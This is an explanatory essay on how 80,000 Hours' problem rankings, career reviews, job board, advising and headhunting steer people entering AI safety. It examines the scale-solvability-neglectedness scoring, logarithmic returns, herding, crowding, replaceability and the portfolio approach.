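# How career-advice rankings influence where people entering AI safety go to work

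## What career-advice organisations publish and how it reaches people entering AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Some people in the field do technical research on AI systems, and others work on the laws, company policies and institutions around them. The field is small and young, with no professional body or standard qualification, so newcomers often turn to organisations that publish career advice. The best known is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that ranks world problems, reviews careers, lists jobs and advises people individually, all for free.

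### 80,000 Hours

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, when they were about to leave Oxford and could find no career advice that compared how much good different jobs do. According to 80,000 Hours, they gave a lecture on the question that February, after which several listeners changed their career plans and several asked them to start an organisation. The name refers to the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

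The project developed within effective altruism, which the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* defines as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. The name also refers to a worldwide community of people who make this a significant part of their lives.

In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its mission as helping people "find high-impact careers", which since early 2025 has mostly meant careers in making advanced AI go well. The staff write for English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45. They also count the language models these people use as part of their audience, so the advice can reach someone who asks a chatbot a career question and never visits the website.

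According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, the organisation had received about £45 million by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is a grantmaking foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is also an employer, and the 80,000 Hours job board lists its open roles. The board's page on the foundation, *Coefficient Giving*, discloses the funding next to those roles and links to a review of grantmaking careers and to podcast interviews about the foundation's work. Readers who arrive through any one of these channels can usually reach the others in a click or two.

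### The channels

A problem profile is an article in which the staff argue how much one more person could achieve by working on a particular world problem. The problem ranking is the ordered list of these profiles, which 80,000 Hours says is meant to find where one more person can do the most good "given how effort is already allocated in society". The September 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* has a menu of core problems that begins with loss of control over AI, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics, and ends with global health and climate change. A second group, "emerging priorities", includes the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a revision that added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and dropped entries such as building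 effective altruism, so two people who read the list a few months apart could have come away with different ideas of what most needed doing.

80,000 Hours publishes career reviews, which assess occupations much as its problem profiles assess problems. It ranks the top career paths roughly by expected impact, assuming the reader would suit each equally well. AI governance and policy comes first and technical AI safety research second. The staff warn that this assumption matters a great deal, because the best openings in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most openings in a higher-ranked one. Readers have to adjust the ranking for their own fit, since 80,000 Hours doesn't know how well each of them would suit a given path.

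With the job board the advice gets down to named employers. The staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, add roles that experts, colleagues and outsiders suggest, and keep those that could help someone work on a top problem or build the skills to do so later. For an employer and a type of role they already know, 80,000 Hours puts the time spent on each listing at "normally less than a minute". Order on the page matters too. Besides sorting by date, users can choose a view that weighs the staff's private rating of a role against its age:

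score = 1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^1.8

At ten working days the divisor is about 63. Another view uses an exponent of 1.1, which lowers the divisor to about 13 and keeps highly rated jobs visible for longer. The staff ask readers to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral. They also say they are likely to miss some kinds of job, including posts at new organisations they have not heard of and posts outside the United States and Britain. Someone who searches only this board will therefore see fewer of those jobs and apply for fewer of them.

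One-on-one advising is the most personal channel and the most selective. Applicants fill in a form, an automated system does the first screening, and those who are accepted have a video call with an adviser. In *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, 80,000 Hours tells applicants that its team is much more likely to accept people who have already engaged with its guides, so many callers have seen the rankings before the call. According to an 80,000 Hours guide to the calls, a conversation with someone early in their career usually starts with their situation, then leaves skills "out of the picture completely" to ask what the world needs, and then returns to what they could do about it, so the choice of problem comes before the choice of job. The same guide encourages people who disagree with the website to apply, though the advisers say they are most able to help those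 open to working on the listed problems or similar ones.

Since 2026, 80,000 Hours has also offered an AI adviser that anyone can use without applying. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable model, according to 80,000 Hours, and can search the job board. Users can also agree to have their details added to the database behind the organisation's headhunting service, which 80,000 Hours says covers jobs that employers never advertise.

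That service, which the staff have also called sourcing, starts with a hiring manager describing the person they want. An AI system then searches a database of candidates and draws up a list, which a human headhunter refines. De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, adds that roughly half of the people who got the jobs had never been in the database. Through sourcing, a candidate in the database can hear from an employer they had not thought of, without anyone consulting a ranking. Several employers can also be directed to the same person.

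The podcast, the videos and the book mostly reach people earlier. The podcast's long interviews with people who work on the ranked problems make particular people and organisations familiar to listeners. The video channel, AI in Context, launched in July 2025 with a film about a scenario in which AI overtakes human control within a few years. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana and Floyd say they aim to cover the risks "and what people can do about them". In 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, the team judged the channel's viewers much less likely than the website's readers to be in the target audience, but also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours another way. The book is a new edition of the career guide, which Penguin Random House published in May 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, it has two new chapters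 on AI, one on the job market and one on why the authors think AI is the most pressing issue.

### Other bodies on the route

An entrant, meaning someone moving into AI safety from study or another job, rarely goes straight from an article to a post. Most of the steps between belong to other organisations, many of which appear in a directory that Joy Larkin keeps for outsiders to the field, Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*:

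- BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, including one on AI strategy and one on governance.
- ARENA is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London for engineers who want to move into alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- MATS, the best-known research fellowship, pairs each fellow with a mentor for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, and many fellows go on to jobs at AI companies.
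- LASR Labs, also in London, puts people in small teams that take one research project through to publication.
- ERA, in Cambridge, offers a ten-week fellowship that covers governance as well as technical work.
- The Astra Fellowship brings people to Berkeley for five months while they move into the field full-time or found an organisation.
- GovAI runs summer fellowships in London and Washington for people interested in policy.

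Probably Good is another career-advice organisation, which covers a wider set of problems and runs its own job board. The EA Opportunities Board specialises in internships, volunteering and similar first steps. Funders, above all Coefficient Giving, make grants that help determine how many fellowships and posts are available.

Career advice also reaches entrants through conversation. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) wrote up what she had learned, mostly from one-on-one conversations at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. Several points came up in more than one conversation. Her advisers may have reached the same view separately, or they may all have read or heard the same things, and an entrant usually cannot tell which.

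### Four choices and one reader

Advice can influence whether a person enters AI safety, which problem they work on, which role they take up, and which employer they join. One choice does not determine the others. For example, a lawyer and an engineer who both decide to work on loss of control may never compete for a job, while two engineers who want to work on different problems may apply to the same company.

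Ruth, an invented reader, is 26 and writes software for an insurance company in Leeds. She had been thinking of moving to a bank, but after a friend sends her the first AI in Context film, she considers AI instead. The advice has influenced her choice of whether to enter the field, and the effect may be large because nothing else in her life was leading her towards AI.

In one evening, two lists influence which problem and which role she chooses. She opens the problem ranking, reads the profile on loss of control, finds it convincing and stops. The next entry was extreme power concentration. If the order had been reversed, she might have read that profile instead and found it convincing too. She then turns to the career reviews, skips governance because she has never worked in policy, and settles on technical research. AI security, a little further down the list, would arguably make better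 use of her knowledge of protecting insurance records.

The advising call could undo some of this. An adviser who hears about Ruth's insurance work may suggest security after all, or introduce her to someone who works in it. The adviser could equally confirm her existing plan, or introduce her to a research group that is short of engineers, in which case the call would influence where she works as well as what role she takes.

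Ruth takes a BlueDot course and applies to ARENA, MATS and LASR Labs, which she knows about because everyone she has spoken to named them. The selective programmes reject at least nine in ten applicants. MATS rejects her, but LASR Labs accepts her, and her project there is on monitoring AI agents for signs of deception. She had no view on the subject beforehand, but the project is now the work she can show employers. An admissions decision and a supervisor's interests have therefore narrowed the problem she works on more than any ranking did. At this step, advice mainly affected where she applied.

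Four months later she finds a research engineer post at a London nonprofit on the job board, tagged as a highlighted role. She applies and gets it. A government team in another city was advertising similar work that week on a site she never visited.

### Herding, crowding and what would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of advice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. That is smaller than, or at least different from, Ruth's whole career change. If Ruth would have read about AI in a newspaper a year later and ended up in the same office, the advice gained the field a year of her work. If the nonprofit would otherwise have hired someone just as good, it gained almost nothing, and the effect depends on where that other candidate went instead. The staff at 80,000 Hours apply a version of this test to their headhunting, counting only cases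 in which an employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route.

Herding is when many people make the same choice because they follow a shared signal or each other rather than judging for themselves. Crowding is when so many people have chosen the same problem, role or employer that each further entrant adds less value. Herding concerns how people choose and crowding concerns the result, so either can occur without the other.

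Readers can herd towards one problem without any of them making a mistake. The marginal value of a problem is the good done by one more person, given how many already work on it. Suppose that on each of two equally important problems, the nth person to join adds 1,000/n units of good. Ten people work on problem A and a hundred on problem B, so the next person would add about 91 units on A and about 10 on B. A ranking puts A first, and ninety readers follow it without thinking for themselves. The last of them becomes the hundredth person on A and still adds 10 units, slightly more than the 9.9 they would have added on B.

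If 300 readers follow the same ranking, the result changes. The last reader becomes the 310th person working on A and adds 3.2 units, about a third of what they could have added on B. The best split of the 300 would have sent 195 of them to A and 105 to B. The ranking was right for the first reader in both cases, and the results differed only because of how many people followed it.

The sum leaves out employers. People work on a problem by joining an organisation that has a vacancy, so an employer may have too many applicants even when the problem it works on has too few workers. If three hundred people apply for one post on a neglected problem, sending another hundred applicants does little for the employer or the problem.

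In answer to readers' questions about its ranking, 80,000 Hours concedes that returns diminish as more people join a problem and that a large enough group does better to spread out. It adds that most of the world will ignore the list, and promises to change the advice if that stops being true. But it also estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks, and only a handful on AI-enabled power grabs, so a readership too small to affect the world's labour force could still be large compared with either group. This leaves open whether published advice still draws people to where they are scarce or has begun to send them where earlier readers have already gone.

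## How the rankings of problems are made

When 80,000 Hours compares problems, it tries to allow for crowding by considering how many people and how much money are already devoted to each one. According to its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the method began at Coefficient Giving, and 80,000 Hours staff developed it further with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. A bibliography on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's discussion site, attributes the article to Robert Wiblin and dates it to April 2016.

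### Three ratios

The staff want to know the marginal value of each problem. Nobody can measure that directly, so they split it into three quantities that they find easier to judge. An essay critical of the method, *Against neglectedness*, writes them out as ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person

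Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person, because the other terms cancel. The share of the problem solved is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, and the proportional increase in resources is the denominator of solvability and the numerator of neglectedness. The same algebra works for an extra dollar.

Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem, and solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends only on how much effort already goes into the problem. If N people work on it, one more person increases the effort by 1/N, which is 1% when N is 100 and 0.01% when N is 10,000.

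When the staff assess neglectedness, they count only effort aimed deliberately at the problem. Most progress against ageing, for example, probably comes from biomedical researchers working on something else. The staff account for those researchers under solvability instead, because extra deliberate effort will achieve less where others have already tried the promising approaches. Engineers who, for commercial reasons, make a chatbot follow instructions more reliably would be a similar case in AI safety.

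The staff turned the ratios into scores using a logarithmic scale on which two points stand for a factor of ten. A problem's total score is the sum of its three scores, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, one with 1,000 gets 6 and one with 10,000 gets 4, unless its funding or number of supporters would give it a lower score.

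The scale score depends on value judgments. A problem gets 12 points if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1%, or if solving it would save 100 million years of healthy life every year, the staff's benchmark for curing cancer. The staff describe trade-offs between such yardsticks as extremely uncertain. If that exchange rate is wrong by a factor of 100, problems that matter mainly for extinction score four points too high or too low relative to problems that matter mainly for health.

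How broadly a problem is defined also affects its ranking. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole. The same applies to AI. The organisation's estimate of fewer than 10,000 people covers everyone working to reduce AI risks. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a figure of only a few thousand for the most important challenges, and its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of the new career guide, gives about 1,000 for alignment and control. All three could be right, since they describe different groups. But counting the narrowest group instead of the widest can raise neglectedness by up to two points, and unless the scorer narrows the scale to match, the problem will look up to ten times more pressing than it is.

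### Logarithmic returns

The three ratios become a prediction about crowding once someone assumes that scale and solvability stay the same as more people join. Call their product k. The marginal value of a problem is then k/N, and adding this up over successive people gives:

total good = k × ln N + a constant

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is why people call these logarithmic returns. Each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of good, about 0.69k, whether it takes ten more people or ten thousand. The earlier example, in which the nth person on each of two problems adds 1,000/n, used this rule with k equal to 1,000.

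Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth a million units of good, and that doubling the workforce would solve 1% of it, which would be worth 10,000 units. Then k is about 14,400.

| People already working on it | Good done by the next person | Newcomers needed for another 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 144 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 14 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1.4 | 10,000 |

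People usually expect a curve like this because the best opportunities are taken first. 80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern across a whole problem, but says returns might increase at very small scales and thinks they more often increase within a single organisation. Using this rule, 80,000 Hours reasons in a note to the ranking chapter that if AI risk and global health were equal in scale and AI received 1% of the resources, work on AI would be about 100 times more effective. It then adjusts for AI's greater stakes and lower tractability, which it treats as roughly cancelling out, and keeps the estimate at 100.

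*Against neglectedness* contains several objections to this method. One is that the middle terms cancel whatever they are, so they tell us nothing. The terms do cancel, but that would happen with any way of splitting up a quantity, and the split is still useful if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The objection about the slope is harder to answer. With k fixed, marginal value falls at the same proportional rate for every problem, but it should fall more slowly for building a sound system of global governance than for eliminating one parasitic disease, because there is far more to do. The curve also fits all-or-nothing problems badly. If a vaccine is worth nothing until someone finishes it, the hundredth researcher may matter as much as the first. The essay's examples include AI safety, if anything short of complete success would still end in disaster.

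The formula also fails when nobody works on a problem, because 1/N is then undefined. In practice, the staff assume that any problem they have not searched thoroughly receives at least $1 million a year, which avoids dividing by zero. But k/N is still largest for problems with very few people working on them, where the staff are also least sure that returns diminish.

In a reply to the essay, a member of staff suggested treating effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent, so that one more person would have a high value in a field with plenty of money and few people. This does not work if returns are logarithmic, because the logarithm of a product splits into separate terms for money and people. The value of another person is then still inversely proportional to the number of people in the field, however much money there is. The organisation would need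 a different returns curve to represent a well-funded field that is short of staff.

### From scores to judgement calls

The first scores covered ten areas. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, records that in 2016 risks from AI ranked highest and health in developing countries ranked lowest, with AI rated over a thousand times more promising. That is a gap of more than six points on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. Readers who disagreed with the assumptions could change them by taking a quiz.

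Solvability was a qualitative score at that stage. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours (2017) redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve, which lets the units cancel. It also limited neglectedness to deliberate effort, because counting accidental effort had proved impractical. 80,000 Hours credited Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in particular with helping on the design, and acknowledged that assigning solvability scores remained difficult.

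Taken literally, some total scores implied that one problem was 10,000 times more pressing than another, but 80,000 Hours says it does not believe the differences are that large. It treats a gap of four points or more as grounds for reasonable confidence that the higher-scoring problem is more pressing, and a gap of three or less as a close call.

Readers could not always work out the order from the summaries alone. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi compared the verbal ratings of three problems. Nuclear security ranked second, and its summary rated it as large in impact, not very neglected, and somewhat to moderately tractable. Factory farming ranked lower, even though its impact was also rated large and it was rated more neglected and at least as tractable. A staff member replied that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call, and that the scale of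 AI risk was 100 to 1,000 times that of factory farming, although the summaries described the two as "very large" and "large". This explains why AI ranked above factory farming, but the reply did not explain why nuclear security did too.

The organisation later stopped publishing scores and its page grouped problems into tiers. Vasco Grilo's *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* describes three tiers: five ranked problems at the top, ten unranked ones that the staff considered similarly pressing but less developed, and ten more that they thought important but would usually place lower. According to the page, the staff would be equally happy to see "some of our readers (say, 10–20%)" work on the second-tier problems.

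In its June 2025 revision, 80,000 Hours replaced the separate categories with a more unified ranking. It removed "building effective altruism" and the other "meta" problems from the list because the staff found it hard to rank ways of solving problems against the problems themselves. It also merged the entry on nuclear weapons into the one on great power conflict. The new entry on AI-enabled power grabs overlapped with an older one on stable totalitarianism, which had been listed among the emerging issues.

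### The list in late 2026

The list has nine entries, one of which is a group of problems. The order has not changed since at least January, when Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reprinted the headings. The estimates of existing effort below come from the ranking chapter, except the one for global health, which comes from the older framework article.

| Place | Problem | Effort it already receives |
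|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of control of advanced AI | about 1,000 people on alignment and control |
| 2 | Extreme power concentration | tens of people |
| 3 | Engineered pandemics | probably under $10 billion a year |
| 4 | Emerging challenges | a handful of people on digital minds |
| 5 | Great power conflict | – |
| 6 | Factory farming | about $400 million a year from philanthropy |
| 7 | Wild animal suffering | – |
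| 8 | Global health | about $300 billion a year |
| 9 | Climate change | about $1.6 trillion a year |

The emerging challenges include digital minds, space governance, the gradual surrender of control to AI under competitive pressure, AI tools for making better decisions, and new weapons that AI could help create.

80,000 Hours calls the first three problems "nearly tied" and says the right person could do even more good by pioneering one of the emerging challenges, which are ranked fourth as a group. The inputs to the ranking are also imprecise. For its list page, 80,000 Hours estimated that preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, a five-hundredth of what climate change receives. In the chapter, the staff claim only that pandemics are at least five times more neglected than climate change. The lower figure is a cautious minimum, so the two are consistent, but they differ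 by a factor of 100, or four points, which is as large as the gap that is supposed to justify confidence.

### Who decides the order

One person at 80,000 Hours now sets the order of the problems. According to the organisation's *Research process and principles*, this person gathers views from inside and outside the organisation and then makes a judgement call, because there is "no formula" for combining them. The staff survey specialists, as well as generalist advisers who share the staff's values. They do not simply defer to specialists on how important a field is, because people who think a field matters are the most likely to enter it.

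Much of the research comes from a few places. Staff at 80,000 Hours draw on research from Coefficient Giving, their biggest funder, and work with Forethought, a research nonprofit that MacAskill set up. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that most of its advisers share its basic worldview and that its staff would probably struggle to find out if that worldview were badly mistaken.

Grilo suspected that the rankings played a major role in the careers of people who get involved in effective altruism. In his post, he asked how they were made in practice, including whether they were averages of individual ratings and, if so, whose ratings and with what weights. Arden Koehler, then the website director and the point person for the list, replied that there was no voting. Koehler collected personal rankings through unpublished surveys, discussed them with colleagues and decided how to combine them, so Koehler's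 own views could be expected to have "an outsized influence". The previous list was another big factor because it was the starting point. The research team, then two people, moved problems up or down more often in response to surveys, feedback or events than after redoing the articles about them.

Koehler said of the missing numbers that the staff had not really based their views on these estimates, which had given "a misleading sense of precision". Grilo suggested using a formal aggregation method, as some forecasting groups do, or building a new scoring model from whatever factors the staff did base their views on. Koehler was unsure that this should be a priority with so little research capacity, and expected any new model to mislead in the same way.

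The worry about precision is reasonable because the scores depend so much on guesses, but it is a weaker reason for publishing a ranking with no scores at all. A numbered list also implies precision, since it puts sixth above seventh without showing how close they are. Under the old rule that a difference of three points or less is a close call, the staff could have published bands or ranges that showed readers which places were firm. Scores that did not drive the decisions would still have explained them poorly, though, and Koehler's answer is more candid on that point.

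### What the order leaves out

A food scientist might be a reasonable fit for work on AI risk and an exceptional fit for work on factory farming. On the old scale for personal fit, that is a difference of two points, or a factor of ten, so she should choose AI only if it is more than ten times as pressing as factory farming. The list ranks AI first and factory farming sixth, which isn't enough information to decide. 80,000 Hours does say that a better fit can multiply someone's impact by 100, and that work on the most pressing problems can be worth 100 to 1,000 times as much as work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. But neither figure shows how much more pressing one problem on the list is than another.

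A ranking also doesn't show how many people each problem can take. Absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers a field can employ, supervise and fund in a given period, and the three ratios have no term for it. Even without such limits, k/N implies that a ranking goes out of date as people join the top problem. In an invented example with roughly the headcounts of the top two problems, problem X has 1,000 people and a k of 12,000, so the next person adds about 12 units. Problem Y has 40 people and a k of 1,000, so the next person adds about 25 units, and Y ranks first. After 43 more people join Y, the two are about level, and beyond that X should rank first.

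Those 43 people would be a small fraction of the more than one thousand people the advisers speak to each year. For a group that large, a more useful guide would be the split at which the next person could contribute equally to either problem. Under logarithmic returns, this happens when headcounts are proportional to k, which here means twelve people on X for every one on Y. 80,000 Hours recommends a similar method, which it calls the portfolio approach, to people who coordinate. They work out the ideal allocation across problems, then see which way the present one needs to move. The old quota of 10–20% of readers was a crude step towards this. The present page says that the staff want a majority of those who engage with the advice to aim for one of the top problems, but don't want all of them to aim for the first one or two. It gives no shares for individual problems.

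The rankings could change as more people work on a problem or as beliefs change. When 80,000 Hours added power grabs, it said the problem might look less pressing once more people had looked into it, but did not say how many people that would take. It also says factory farming and global health would rise relative to AI for a reader who rejected its views on the speed and importance of AI, existential risk (the risk of permanently losing humanity's future potential), future generations and backing uncertain work. If that reader also gave no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. A reader who cared only about people alive today but still expected transformative AI by 2030 might keep AI and pandemics at the top.

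Problems lower in the ranking have already moved a long way. In the discussion of Grilo's post, a commenter noted that climate change was fifth among the top problems, while factory farming and global health were outside that group. Climate change is now last, below both. Further corrections to the lower rankings may be slow, because since April 2025 the staff have not been actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI, and they expect their views on those problems to go out of date.

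## The view that rankings move people towards neglected problems

Staff at 80,000 Hours see their rankings as a remedy for existing crowding. They argue that most people who want to do good choose familiar causes, where others have often taken the best opportunities, and that a ranking by marginal value leads some of those people to problems that most of the world has overlooked. They also say that too few people follow their advice to fill these gaps, and that they would change the list if one began to fill. Such a ranking favours uncrowded problems almost by definition. The rest of the argument is empirical and depends on what readers would otherwise have done, how many of them act on the advice and how quickly the staff revise it.

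### Familiar causes

80,000 Hours (2016) warned in an early version of its career guide that people can easily end up working on a problem that already gets a lot of attention, where they will have less impact. In the new edition, 80,000 Hours supports this by citing figures that only 5% of charitable donations in the United States go to international issues and about 45% of US graduates enter education, health or public administration. It says the United States spends $1.7 trillion a year on welfare and has about 40 million people in relative poverty, whereas aid from all countries comes to under $200 billion a year and 800 million people live in extreme poverty. Giving to animals follows a similar pattern, with one of Britain's best-funded animal charities providing a comfortable home for retired working donkeys.

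These figures describe the average donor or graduate, and many teachers and nurses never set out to choose a cause. The people who read 80,000 Hours may be quite different. The argument fits a student who finds the site while applying to medical school, but not someone who has already decided on AI safety, because that person left the familiar causes before reading any advice.

### Gaps in the world's effort

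80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* says the best an individual can do is find "the biggest gaps in existing efforts" and help fill them. The FAQ on the organisation's problems page puts this in terms of a "world portfolio". It asks readers to imagine the ideal allocation of resources across all social issues, identify the issues furthest from it, and pick one they are well placed to work on. 80,000 Hours expects the answers to look odd, because if working on these problems were common sense, they would already have more attention and "we'd need to derank them".

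The staff also write in the FAQ that if everyone took their advice, the list "would need to be totally different", but that this will unfortunately probably never happen. They point out that the world would stop functioning if everyone tried to prevent an AI takeover. Since they expect most of the world to ignore the list, they take what other people do as given and look for what is left undone.

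The staff at 80,000 Hours want their readers to spread out across problems, partly because of diminishing returns. Another reason is that exploring a new problem helps show whether it is promising, and others can follow if it is. In a post on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours added that working on more problems builds the capacity to tackle them, and that all these reasons grow stronger as a community grows.

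The promise to revise the list is harder to assess. When 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs in 2025, it said they might deserve even more consideration than AI takeover because so few people worked on them. Its new career guide asks whether, now that AI risk is less neglected, there are "weirder, more niche issues" that someone could find "ahead of the crowd". The staff are clearly looking for other neglected problems, but they have not lowered AI risk, which has been at the top since 2016. They say faster progress in AI has made the problem more urgent. That could be right, but AI risk is not yet an example of a problem moving down the list as more people work on it.

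### AI risk in 2016

AI risk is the best example of the list promoting a problem before it was popular. In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced a new problem profile that April, describing the work as "mostly neglected" and putting total research funding at well under $10 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also called the cause "highly neglected in important respects", because most of the growing AI research field was working on other things.

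The first results were small. In its annual review that December, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that it had identified a shortage of technical safety researchers in 2015 and published a career review of the role, which had received more than 8,000 views. The staff found 46 people with a relevant technical background who wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours, and found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. One of the 46 had taken a job at a leading AI company, and another had joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

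One of the people in the review is Frances Ding, a Harvard undergraduate who had mostly been planning to go to medical school. Ding said 80,000 Hours had made her question how much difference she would make "as one of many almost identically trained doctors". She decided to work on AI safety, partly because she thought it was more neglected. This is how the correction is supposed to work, although the staff had picked her case as a highlight and acknowledged that effective altruism might have led her to change careers anyway.

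In the review's wider figures, however, 16 of the 32 career changes from 2015 and 2016 that the staff rated most valuable led to effective altruism organisations, and only four led to AI safety or related study. Most of the keenest readers didn't go straight to AI safety, even though it ranked highly.

The field grew. A later profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, put spending on the worst risks at around $50 million in 2020 and the number of people working directly on them at about 300. The staff had recommended the problem while the field was still small and, as Todd points out in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, long before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that a ranking can identify a neglected problem early, but much weaker evidence for someone deciding today, because the staff made the recommendation when one extra person could noticeably enlarge the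 field.

### Replaceability

Readers who are told to spread out still need to know where each of them should go. 80,000 Hours has separate advice on this, which it first set out in 2016 in *The value of coordination*. It warns against "single-player thinking", which means working out your best option assuming that nobody else will change what they do. This is reasonable when other people won't react to you, but it goes wrong in a community whose members want similar things and adjust to each other's choices.

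The usual example is replaceability. Suppose a job is worth 100 units of good, and there is an 80% chance that Bob would take it if Amy did not. A single-player calculation credits Amy with only 20 units, because the job would probably have been done anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* adds a term for the people Amy frees up. If Bob's next-best job is worth 70 units, an 80% chance of freeing him to do it adds 56, which brings Amy's total to 76. She can compare that with the good she would do elsewhere.

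Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, apologised for 80,000 Hours' part in spreading the simpler calculation, which had led many people to conclude that they should earn money to donate instead of working for a charity. One of Todd's objections was that Amy might not replace anyone, because some charities had donors ready to fund any candidate above a certain standard, so each good applicant could mean an extra post. If Amy does replace Bob, he may replace someone else, and so on. Todd thought this chain would end either at a job that would otherwise have stayed empty or at the best job that nobody had yet taken.

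80,000 Hours had seen the opposite chain when hiring a researcher. Several candidates did not join because they thought they were replaceable. Robert Wiblin eventually took the post, and was probably better at it than they would have been, but had to leave his job running the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague moved half his time from the Global Priorities Project to cover for Wiblin, and that project then had to look for a new director. 80,000 Hours thought hiring one of the others would have avoided two disruptive moves.

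This argument depends on the freed person finding other useful work. If Bob's next-best job is worth only 10 units, Amy's total falls from 76 to 28. Todd was describing organisations that had money but could not find enough people. But where programmes reject nine in ten applicants, the chain may end with someone who cannot get into the field.

### Two people and two jobs

Comparative advantage means being better suited to a role relative to the other people available. The example in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* has two people, Carlie and Dave, and two jobs. The numbers are the units of good each would do:

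| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Suppose Dave and Carlie are choosing between outreach and research, and a second person in either job would add nothing. Both of them would do more good in outreach. If Dave takes outreach and Carlie takes research, they produce 4 + 2 = 6 units. If they swap, they produce 7 + 1 = 8. So Dave should do research, even though Carlie would be better at it, because he gives up only three units by leaving outreach and she would give up five.

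The answer depends on the assumptions. If outreach has room for Carlie and Dave at full value, both should do it, for a total of 11. If Dave will do outreach regardless, Carlie should do research, because 2 units are better than none. Comparative advantage therefore matters only when at least some people respond to what others do, and either extra people in a role add less or the roles depend on each other.

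In a market, Carlie and Dave could learn some of this from wages. The staff say that people trying to do good cannot rely on prices for this, and suggest asking hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what those candidates would do if turned down. They also recommend surveys over gut impressions. Someone whose friends are all excellent programmers may wrongly conclude that programming isn't their comparative advantage, when the field as a whole is short of programmers.

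### The portfolio approach

The portfolio approach applies the same reasoning to a whole community, with each member looking for the move that would bring it closer to its ideal allocation. In *Doing good together*, the staff give a rough split for a community that agrees completely about priorities:

- 40% on the most effective problem
- 23% on the next one or two
- 12% on research into priorities
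- 15% across neglected problems that might later come first
- 10% on work with a high probability of success

They warn that any of these figures could easily be wrong by ten points or more, and they assume that each area could absorb a similar amount of extra resources. Even so, in a group that agreed on the top problem, most people would be working on something else.

According to Todd, Greg Lewis, a doctor who researched the impact of medicine for 80,000 Hours, thought AI risk might be the higher priority in general but chose public health because it matters for pandemics and few people in the community had the training. If he had gone only by the order of the ranking, he would have favoured AI.

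Few readers can do the full calculation, since they cannot see who else is about to move. The staff of 80,000 Hours admit that the ideal allocation is very hard to know, and the skills survey they link to is from 2019. They also doubt that the community has spread out enough. They thought 150 to 900 people in a community of 3,000 dedicated members should be exploring new problems or approaches full-time, and guessed that the real number was lower. Members of this community are the people most likely to have read the advice, and 80,000 Hours says almost all of them cluster in the top couple of areas or stick to ones that are already popular.

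### The size of the field

The main objection is that an influx too small to affect the world's workforce could still make AI safety crowded. A thousand more people would roughly double the number working on alignment and control.

People who defend the rankings can answer that how much this matters depends on what the reader would have done otherwise. Suppose the next person to enter AI safety adds 12 units of good, the next to enter pandemic work adds 10, and the same person would add 0.12 in an ordinary career. Suppose too that the value of another person in AI safety is inversely proportional to the size of the field. Someone in the ordinary career would do more good by switching to AI safety until the field was 100 times its present size. Someone in pandemic work would do more good by switching only until the field had grown by a fifth, which for a field of 1,000 people means 200 more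 entrants. So a fairly crowded field can still be a good choice for Ruth, who was thinking of moving to a bank, but a poor one for a biologist already working on pandemics.

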